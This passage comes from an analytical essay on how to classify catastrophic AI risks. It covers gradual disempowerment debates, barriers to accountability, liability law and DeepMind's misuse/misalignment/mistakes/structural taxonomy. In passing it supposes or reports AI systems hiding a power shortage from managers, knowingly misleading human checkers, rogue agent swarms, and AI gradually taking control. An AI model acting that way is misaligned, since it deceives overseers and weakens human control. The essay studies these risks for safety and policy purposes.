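Shulman admitted the argument could fail if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he considered this unlikely.

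Critch answered with an example of a change too gradual to alarm anyone. Two rival cultures both want to preserve human values. A group in one of them, whose AI systems serve it faithfully throughout, begins to favour efficiency over everything else, and that culture becomes more productive. By the time its leaders notice, they have little power over the group, and the other culture is copying the change to keep up.

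Christiano asked why the group would win. Critch had suggested that production-minded parts of different cultures would cooperate better with one another than whole cultures would. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose business to one that sold its methods, so competition should favour selling. Critch gave no example that answered this objection, and the cooperation he described remains the least supported step in his argument.

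Another participant offered a version of the Flash War in which no AI system is disloyal. Leaders delegate military decisions to systems they wrongly believe are competent. The systems recommend automatic threats of retaliation and honestly assure the leaders that the threats are safe. Something then triggers the threats, and the fighting moves too quickly for anyone to intervene.

Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over so much to systems that were so bad at forecasting. The participant replied that leaders might see the systems do well at other tasks and assume they could forecast well too, especially if competition left little time for tests. Governments have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control during a war, they might think the AI systems were better at fighting it than they themselves were.

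The exchange shows that Shulman's argument assumes his advisers are accurate as well as honest, while single/single alignment guarantees only that they try to help. The traffic experiment by Hammond and colleagues is a small real example of this difference. Each model followed the rule it had learned, but the pair still usually failed. More capable systems might have noticed the conflict and agreed on a rule, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not that it will persist.

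During the discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would progressively give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. He said both estimates had fallen considerably in about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such dangers and governments had begun pressing for regulation. The estimates were his opinions in 2021 and were not based on a model.

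### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, returned to the question with a broader account. Critch had started from competition among companies, whereas they asked why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, and this need protects people even when they are not trying to steer anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove the protection by making people unnecessary:

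| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People earn money by working and spend it on what they want | Income goes elsewhere, and production follows the money |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so ideas that destroy communities tend to disappear | AI can create and spread ideas whether or not people benefit |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | Governments tax AI profits and automate offices, police and armies |

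In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies would have strong reasons to break this link between output and human income by replacing workers with AI, which they can copy cheaply and run continuously. Most of the taxes and rules on human labour also do not currently apply to AI. People have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the replacement.

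Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the transition with a simple model of automation, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. People watching wages might therefore see no cause for concern until late in the process.

Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment is close to the ending of the Production Web, although Kulveit and colleagues would also count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe.

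The evidence is strongest for the state. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxes, and their citizens often have less political influence. The cultural evidence is weaker. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile character called Sydney. Users and journalists published the conversations, which later entered the training data of other models, and some of those models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of instruction. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the character spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily, though they acknowledge that it has done little harm.

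One might hope that a healthy state would correct an unhealthy economy. Kulveit and colleagues answer that power moves between the three systems in whichever direction people push it. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else:

- If a government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains power over those people's income while depending less on their taxes.
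- If it regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what voters hear.
- If voters receive more power over the government, harmful changes in culture affect the government more directly.

This is a problem for the remedy that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends. Chin's diagram follows the economic route, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. He concludes that much of the work has to happen downstream of the technology, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. That would interrupt that sequence, but it would also leave people dependent on whoever pays them.

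Kulveit and colleagues say that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system met its own local goals. This doesn't quite answer Christiano, since a system can meet every local goal and still fail its principal, as his drifting chief executive does. Kulveit and colleagues' terminology adds to the difficulty, because they call any system, including a whole economy, "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want. In their sense, a society can be misaligned even when its AI systems are aligned.

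They also quote a later and much higher estimate by Critch. In 2024 he gave a 50% chance that humanity, after developing artificial general intelligence, would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result, with most of the handover between 2030 and 2040.

### Who counts as the principal?

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper, calls this a "Phase 2" problem, one that people would still face after solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse. Critics doubt that much of the problem would remain. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt renewed Kosoy and Christiano's 2021 objection, saying he did not find the scenario plausible if single/single alignment worked and cost little extra.

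Greenblatt expected people to ask their AI systems how a new form of government or company would affect them, and to choose something else if the answer was that everyone would lose power. He thought this would happen even without coordination, because shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power. He regarded the risk of some people seizing power from others as a different danger with different remedies.

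Kulveit replied that companies and governments, rather than individuals, usually build and deploy advanced AI, and that they will align it to themselves. He thought that these institutions serve people less well than they appear to, and that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve an institution more than they direct it. If an official asked a government AI system how to avoid losing power, the system might answer that the government needs drastic reform, but that the system cannot help because the law forbids it to destabilise the state.

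The answer depends on whether a principal can be an organisation or must be a person. If organisations count, every AI system could serve its principal while every human being lost influence. If each system ultimately has to serve particular people, total disempowerment is much harder to explain, because somebody would have to stop giving orders in their own interest.

Kulveit's answer is incomplete. Tom Davidson, who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in a later exchange why the officials in charge wouldn't see the problem coming and change the system's goals. A state also has formal goals, such as protecting its people, and an AI system aligned to the state might pursue them. Kulveit's argument is most persuasive for institutions whose real incentives differ greatly from their stated purposes.

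Another *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author conceded that aligned systems might help their principals escape destructive competition, but thought this would depend on how hard it was to coordinate. He imagined a government whose factions keep editing a powerful AI system's instructions. The system never arranges international cooperation and ends up promoting the growth of one part of the power structure. Greenblatt agreed that aligning AI to a target so at odds with humanity could be an existential problem.

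In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the co-author David Duvenaud made a similar point about individuals. He said that ordinary competition could still produce a race to the bottom even if each person's AI were perfectly aligned with them.

### Would people take good advice?

In 2021, Steven Byrnes, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, thought Christiano was wrong to infer that if people end up miserable or dead, their AI systems must have ignored their preferences. A person's preferences can conflict. Someone may want to live a long life, avoid conflict at work and never question a cherished belief. An AI system that respects the last two wishes could be following the person's preferences even as it leads to disaster.

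In Byrnes's pessimistic view, which he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", an AI system that gives people what they want will not supply wisdom they lack. He imagined half of all decision-makers letting their AI systems negotiate a treaty to keep AI under supervision, while the other half considered this stupid. In that case, the race to reduce supervision would continue. His other example came from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when US rules restricted testing. If half the officials had asked an AI system how to permit tests and half had asked how to follow the rules without embarrassment, the restrictions might well have stayed in place.

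Developers could respond by making AI systems give more weight to preferences people would endorse after reflection. Byrnes thought this might help, but the wisdom would then come from the developers. The system would also be steering its users instead of simply obeying them, so the developers would have to choose correctly the first time.

A reader was more hopeful, arguing that if only 1% of people listened to good advice, people might lose 99% of their influence over the future, but only once. Those who listened could keep the rest and help others do better. This argument is reasonable where influence can be divided, like wealth. It is much weaker for the treaty, which fails unless nearly everyone takes part.

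### Disempowerment of everyone, or of most people?

Davidson's main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* was that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. Wages may disappear, but people will still own companies, land and shares. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition should keep those wages low because AI workers are easy to copy, and governments can tax them. AI systems can also invest on behalf of people who don't understand the new economy.

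He applied the same reasoning to culture and the state. AI may produce most films and news, but people with money will choose which to pay for. Citizens may lose influence over their governments, but he saw no convincing reason why the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies would lose theirs. These leaders would number only a few dozen, and they would have truthful AI advisers and repeated chances to cooperate. He guessed that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

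Defenders of the paper questioned whether ownership would protect people. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but people with no useful work to do depend completely on the state to protect their property. Kulveit compared future owners to the British king, who has almost no say in how the government spends the taxes that officials collect in his name. He also doubted that money would give people control over culture, since culture shapes what they want to buy. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money already influence some of the world's richest people.

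A reader objected that kings lost their power through violence or the threat of it. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by peaceful surrenders elsewhere. The objection weakens the analogy, but not Kulveit's narrower point that people can keep a title to something for centuries after losing control of it.

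One of the co-authors suggested a way for the leaders to lose too. A ruler might accept great wealth and power for a hundred years and let an AI system take over after that. Others would then have to make similar bargains or fall behind. Davidson replied that the ruler could just as easily hand over to a system that represented the ruler's interests. The bargain makes sense only if such a system would be less competitive, or if the ruler doesn't care what happens after the hundred years.

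Estimates are difficult to compare because people group the outcomes differently. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave roughly 40% to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, and 20% to AI systems scheming to take over. Davidson separates the outcomes that this participant combined, so their estimates may differ less than they seem to.

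Davidson also thought society could wait to address the problem, because if people lose influence gradually, they will understand it better once it begins and will have more capable AI to help them. He doubted that moderately misaligned systems would stay that way for years. Millions of AI researchers working at more than 100 times human speed would probably either solve the remaining problems or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

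Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence because institutions depend on them. A strike works because an employer needs workers, and a mass protest can succeed because soldiers may refuse to shoot. If this is right, waiting is risky, because people have the most power to resist before automation has gone far, when the danger is also hardest to see.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include too little resistance. He finds that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues both describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and none that would slow the process. He makes a related criticism of a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama,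 in which AI systems improve themselves and limited resources are the only outside disturbance.

People react to what they believe about a technology, so even false beliefs can have real effects. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take control may organise against it or embrace it long before it is able to. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity" and thinks the most serious disruption may come from such reactions as well as from advanced AI itself.

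Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is only partly fair. They describe forces that limit harm, such as a government's need for willing soldiers, and argue that AI would weaken them. They also argue that people wouldn't notice and coordinate because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion. But they say much less about the political movements that mass unemployment would probably create. Jedlička's historical examples can't show whether such movements would succeed, but they make a smooth decline less believable than one with strikes, reversals and possibly wars.

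Organised resistance doesn't depend on AI systems serving their principals, so it could prevent a catastrophe even if every critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* were wrong about alignment. But it could also cause one, for example if two governments that both feared losing control escalated a conflict while their AI systems did exactly what they asked.

### The premises behind each answer

People who think single/single alignment would be enough assume that it means more than obedience. They expect AI systems to understand the long-term effects of their actions, tell their principals about them and refuse to exploit their principals' short-sightedness. They also assume that somebody with enough power will listen, and that the systems will serve people, because a system that serves only an institution might protect the institution at everyone's expense.

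People who think these catastrophes could happen even if every AI served its principal have to assume that coordination would stay difficult even when everyone has excellent advice. They also have to assume that each party would find the losses small or distant enough to accept, even though the total would be fatal. If they predict extinction or the disempowerment of everyone, they must also explain why the last powerful people would accept that outcome. Critch and Kulveit give plausible accounts of how most people could lose control, but their explanations of why the last powerful people would accept it are weaker.

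How much alignment reduces performance matters on either view. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects that researchers may find a way to align AI but that companies will not use it, because aligned systems will perform worse than their competitors. An investigator who asked what the AI systems were trying to do would accurately classify the resulting catastrophe as misalignment, but that would not explain why companies rejected a known solution. Process-based categories would become redundant for extinction only if alignment were enough to prevent it and barely reduced performance. Greenblatt argued that alignment would be enough, provided that it barely reduced performance.

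## Does talk of a rogue AI hide the people and institutions responsible?

Suppose a newspaper reports the blackout under the headline "Rogue AI leaves a region in the dark". If the system had hidden the shortfall from its managers, the headline would be fairly accurate. But readers wouldn't learn from it what the developer, the utilities and the regulator had done.

Critics of headlines about a rogue AI expect readers to look for the fault in the machine and ask fewer questions of the people who built, bought, deployed or failed to regulate it. They argue that those people then escape blame and have less reason to take care next time. These are all claims about how people react, so the critics could be right even if the headlines are true.

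The complaint that talk of rogue AI hides the people and institutions responsible came up again in 2026, after swarms of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that the swarms had a relatively mundane explanation. He added that people who talk about AI "going rogue" mean one very specific type of AI system. Thirty years earlier, critics already worried about people blaming ordinary software.

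### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as organisations handed more of their work to computers, people would suffer more harms that nobody answered for. In her account, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through their own fault, and they are accountable if they step forward to answer for it. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, revised the list for machine learning.

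The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding out who is to blame when many people contributed to a system. Software already had this problem in 1996, because no one person in a company made every decision, separate groups of engineers wrote separate parts, each program depended on others, and the hardware was sometimes at fault. Machine learning adds more people. One group may choose the data and define the task, another may train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, and a third may monitor it in use.

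Many companies also start from a general-purpose model that someone else trained. If a small firm adapts such a model to a narrow job and the model causes harm, the fault may lie with the model's makers for not stating its limits, with the firm for not checking them, or with both. Cooper and colleagues think tracing such harms is difficult but technically possible. The problem of many hands can arise even inside one company, which Critch and Russell's decision tree would treat as a unified group. A court could hold that company responsible without knowing which team made the mistake, but the company would still need to know in order to fix the mistake.

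"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability because developers can describe them as unavoidable. As debugging tools improve, an error that used to look like bad luck can come to look like negligence. But machine learning makes errors easier to excuse, because any statistical model will make some. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. It would be wrong about roughly 60 of every 1,000 patients, and its developers could tell each of them that it was performing as promised. If it did worse, they could call the extra errors a bug. In either case, no one would have to explain who decided that 60 errors were acceptable.

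A computer becomes a scapegoat when it does a job in which a person would once have taken the blame. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet helps cause the harm but doesn't intend it. For the same reason, Cooper and colleagues dislike the popular phrase "accountable algorithms". Developers can also blame chance. Changing the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a model detects tumours, so a developer may blame a missed tumour on randomness.

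The comparison with a bullet works well for a model that misreads a scan, but less well for a system that hides a power shortage from its managers, because a bullet does not change course when somebody tries to stop it. An investigator can recognise this difference without holding the system morally responsible.

Ownership without liability means companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does, often in terms of service that users accept with a click. Some refuse independent audits because their systems are trade secrets. Others blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

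The barriers can change. When models treated some groups of people unfairly, many computer scientists traced the problem to biased training data and developed methods to correct for it, though they could have called it a bug or an unavoidable property of statistics. They also came to expect other developers to address it.

### Accidents that companies could expect

Critics of AI safety research object to the word "accident" for a similar reason. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defines an accident as a case in which a designer had a certain task in mind but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". It sorts safety problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of these problems with real cases.

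One problem is how a system can learn by trial and error without doing harm. Raji and Dobbe matched it with two fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in Florida in 2016 and a self-driving Uber in 2018. Both companies were improving their software with data from public roads, so Raji and Dobbe thought they should have expected failures. Uber's managers could check afterwards whether their test drivers had been watching the road, but rarely did. The Tesla driver could have overridden the car but relied on it too heavily, and the car's attention check, which tracked his use of the steering wheel, did not work well. Both companies had the kind of safety feature that technical researchers recommend, but the people involved did not use it effectively.

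Raji and Dobbe write that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the United States, gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. In its final report, however, the board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight, which it traced to the company's safety culture, as a contributing factor.

The 2016 definition also assumes that the designer meant well. Raji and Dobbe point out that companies can knowingly gain from what harms other people. They discuss a lawsuit against Netflix over a contest to improve its recommendations that had exposed customers' viewing records. They doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise if American law didn't protect video records unusually strongly.

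Their other case has no obvious culprit. A cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the tool relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a very effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The programme shut down before any doctor felt confident enough to use the tool on patients. The main mistake was choosing machine learning for work in which a handful of new cases can change the right answer.

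Four hand-picked cases cannot show how often institutions matter more than technical faults, but they do point to a gap in the definition, because a company may expect a failure, or know that its product harms others, and continue anyway.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) made a related criticism of the first International AI Safety Report, published that January. It drew on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how equipment, people and organisations work together. Nancy Leveson, the field's best-known writer, warns against confusing reliability with safety. An accurate facial recognition system can be dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a minority, while aviation can safely use an unreliable weather model because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes. In the blackout, the four systems were dangerous together because they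 all reliably bought power at the lowest price.

The report that Dobbe criticised described malfunctions as a source of unintended harm, even when users mean none. He asked whose intentions this referred to. Ordinary users may be unable to spot a fault, but once developers know that a kind of malfunction occurs, they can foresee the harm. Focusing on the user's intentions risks creating what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a nearby person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. In the Uber case, for example, Arizona prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

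The 2025 report did discuss competitive pressure and recognise a need for system safety, as Dobbe acknowledged, so his complaint was partly about emphasis. The complaint still applies to the 2026 edition, in which Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under malfunctions. Dobbe advised avoiding general-purpose AI in many safety-critical settings and building simpler systems that engineers can analyse.

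### Builders or users?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that warned of "powerful digital minds" and asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, replied in a statement from the research institute Gebru founded, DAIR (2023).

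They argued that such language leads people to trust AI systems too much and to attribute agency to the wrong party. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold those companies accountable for what their products generate. They also thought the letter distracted people from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. The statement gives no evidence that concern about future AI reduces concern about these harms, although newspapers and legislatures have limited time for both.

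Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also object to treating AI as an independent being. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and expect it to have large effects. They criticise both utopian and dystopian accounts for tending to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan applied this view to government restrictions in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens parties who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that when a government stops a company from releasing a model, the burden falls on the toolmaker instead of the criminals who would misuse the tool, and the public loses the tool's benefits.

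Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions on the spread of AI would work for long. Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and a rival state can match the leading systems within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They accept some milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

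Critics who agree that AI is a human product can still disagree about which people should be held responsible for it. The 2023 statement holds builders accountable for what their systems produce. Kapoor and Narayanan, at least when writing about misuse, place direct responsibility on the malicious user and worry about restricting builders. A government that stopped talking about rogue AI would still have to choose between these positions.

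Both positions also depend on how much control people have over the technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* presents the normal-technology and superintelligence views as opposing worldviews, and says that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. If that is right, describing AI as an ordinary tool could also mislead people by suggesting that its operators have more control than they do.

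### Is a known side effect an accident?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) objects to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. He thinks that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. To him, "accident" suggests an effect that nobody could have predicted, which excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but he thinks hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, while most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

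Steven Byrnes replied that people still need a way to distinguish cases where an AI system kills everyone and the people who switched it on wanted that from cases where they did not. Byrnes found that newcomers tend to assume he means the deliberate case, even after he has repeatedly said otherwise. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Critch and Russell would probably classify such a side effect as willful indifference.

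Rohin Shah, whose work on threat models the DeepMind group used, had the opposite impression of the terms "accident" and "structural". When a company releases a product, he thought, "accident" invites people to ask why the company had not dealt with the problem. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents, for example, and they blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounded to him as if the problem lay in the structure and no particular person or organisation was at fault.

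Krueger called this a good point. He still thought "structural" was often the better description, but he could see a rhetorical argument against using it. He worried that people would respond to the word "accident" by simply telling developers to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

Other replies show that the meaning of "accident" depends on the field. Byrnes noted that President Carter's commission on "the accident at Three Mile Island", a partial meltdown at a nuclear plant in 1979, assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter said that in aviation the word means little more than an unplanned and undesired loss, and thought Leveson defined it roughly the same way. People who work on road safety, however, are dropping "accident" because they think it suggests that nobody is at fault.

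One reader proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Rob Bensinger also objected to "accident", because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate, but he expected these replacements to backfire. He thought that a researcher who does not feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was about someone else, and that arguments about developers' psychology would distract people from the properties of the AI system.

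Shah's point is a problem for sociotechnical classifications generally. Each of the four utilities could say that the market forced it to buy late, and if that becomes the explanation, none of them has to answer for what it did. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) contains two phrases that can draw attention away from the company. "Rogue agents" focuses on the software, while "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complex and tightly connected systems will eventually produce, could suggest that nobody could have prevented it.

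Competitive pressure can explain a decision without excusing it. The Uber engineers who disabled the emergency brake were under pressure, but they could have told somebody that the car was less safe. Companies also help create the pressures they later cite. Cooper and colleagues describe how the software industry persuaded the US Congress that legal constraints would stifle innovation. A company that lobbied against a minimum power reserve would have a weak excuse if it later blamed the lack of one for having to buy late.

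By the end of the discussion, Krueger and Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse should not be the only two categories. Byrnes imagined a war in which the generals on each side use AI to try to win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. The AI systems do what the generals ask, and Byrnes did not think either side had necessarily misused them. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended the outcome. Krueger and Byrnes still disagreed about whether such cases are central or can usually be set aside.

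### Agents and employers

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can call an AI system an agent and still blame its makers. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it can reach a goal without detailed instructions, affects the world without a person in between, acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. For example, a search engine used for a literature review has little agency, because the user has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the review. A system that does all of this when given only a topic has more.

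Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" deliberately, to reject the view that designers fully control what their software does. They argue that people who assume software cannot have agency will not notice when they are handing their own agency over to it. They agree with critics that talk of AI agency can obscure human labour and decisions, but they think this is a reason to study the agency of AI systems carefully, not to deny that it exists.

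Chan and colleagues compare the makers and operators of AI with employers. If a delivery company hires a driver with a record of dangerous driving and the driver injures somebody, a court can hold the company liable for negligent hiring. The company is responsible for putting that driver on the road, even though the driver made the decisions there. Similarly, a utility that gives a system a broad goal and no supervision is more responsible for any harm if it knows that such systems sometimes choose harmful means.

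The comparison has limits. An employee can pay damages or go to prison, but an AI system can't, so all the liability has to fall on people and organisations. An employer can also check a driver's record, but a utility that buys an AI system has to rely mostly on what the developer tells it. This is a good reason to place some of the duty on the developer.

The evidence is mixed on whether people excuse the makers of AI systems that they regard as agents. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents did not usually treat the robots as moral agents and tended to hold the developers responsible. But Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI system more than the user when the system itself had chosen the harmful means. Both results come from invented cases, so they are weak evidence of what a jury or a legislature would do after a real disaster.

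### How the law deals with many contributors

Legislators and courts can hold people responsible for a harm with several causes without first deciding which was the main one. One way is to name a responsible party in advance, as the European Union's AI Act does with the "provider". This is the company or person that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Providers of systems that the act classes as high-risk will have to manage foreseeable risks, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and report serious incidents. Organisations that use these systems will also have duties, including assigning competent people to oversee them.

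Under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, becomes the provider. Critch and Russell's tree has no such test, though regulators will have to apply the act's test case by case. A provider's duties also depend on how the act classifies the system. The act lists safety components used in supplying electricity as high-risk, but software that only buys power would probably not count as a safety component.

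Courts in many countries can apply joint and several liability when the wrongdoing of several parties combines to cause a single injury. Each party then owes the victim the full amount. The victim can collect it from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the others.

Suppose a court finds the four utilities equally at fault for $100 million of damage, and one of them is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victims can still collect the full $100 million, and each of the other three ends up paying about $33 million. If each utility owed only its own share, the three would pay $25 million each and the victims would lose the remaining $25 million. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability because it can make a rich company that was slightly careless pay for a poor one that was very careless.

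The victims would first have to show that each utility had helped to cause the blackout. Suppose the region could have coped with two late buyers but not with three. Each utility could then point out that the lights would have gone out even if it had bought its power early. If a court asked only whether the harm would have happened without a particular defendant's conduct, all four would escape liability. To avoid this result, many courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

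Market-share liability allows victims to seek damages when they cannot identify which company harmed them. The California Supreme Court introduced it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* in 1980. Judith Sindell had developed a cancerous tumour, which she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would have to pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

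The rule is inaccurate in any one case but reasonably fair over many cases. If the drug injured 1,000 people and one company sold 30% of it, that company's pills probably injured about 300 of them. Paying 30% of the damages in all 1,000 cases costs the company about as much as paying in full for those 300.

This reasoning works when the products are interchangeable and equally dangerous, as DES pills were. American courts have rarely applied the rule to anything else, and AI models from different companies can vary widely in how dangerous they are. The rule could suit a case where someone is harmed by one of many nearly identical copies of a model and cannot tell who was running it. In the blackout, however, everyone knows which utilities bought late, and all four contributed to the same shortage, so the rule would not fit.

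Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms to which many parties contribute. Under strict liability, a party has to compensate victims even if nobody can show that it did anything wrong. Cooper and colleagues would impose it on those best placed to prevent the harm, who would then have a reason to take extra care. A developer that expected to pay for regional blackouts would probably test several copies of its product in one market. Regulators are the hardest to hold liable this way, because governments are often difficult to sue for failing to regulate.

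Liability also has less effect on the largest risks. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to sue. For risks on this scale, legislators have to impose duties that apply before the harm occurs.

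## Do agent-centred categories show where to intervene?

Legislators who impose duties before a catastrophe happens need someone who can carry them out. Defenders of agent-centred classification think its main advantage is that it identifies such a party. On their view, a category is useful if someone can act on it, and a company that develops an AI system can act at several points. It chooses the data and feedback used in training, it can test the system before release, and it can limit or withdraw the system afterwards. Competitive pressure may explain why four utilities bought their power late, but nobody can retrain it as a developer can retrain an AI system.

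This defence doesn't require misalignment to be the deepest cause of a catastrophe. A doctor may classify infections by which antibiotic cures them, even if overcrowded housing explains why they spread. A housing minister trying to slow the spread would need a different classification.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

The fullest statement of the defence comes from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how a developer could prevent AI from doing severe harm to humanity. They have in mind systems at least as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because they thought such systems might plausibly exist by 2030, they preferred measures that a developer could quickly add to its existing training methods. They consider four areas of risk:

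| Area | What happens | Example | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | A hostile person |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | It gives answers that convince human checkers, although it has the information that they are wrong | A hostile AI system |
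| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance | A complex world |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | People gradually lose control as AI takes over political and economic responsibilities | Incentives and culture |

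"Knowingly" is meant broadly here, so a system counts as knowing the reason for its output if that reason lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system cannot state it. A lending system that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned if part of the model changes its evaluation of them because of their group. A system that jokes about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral has only made a mistake, because nobody told it where the user was.

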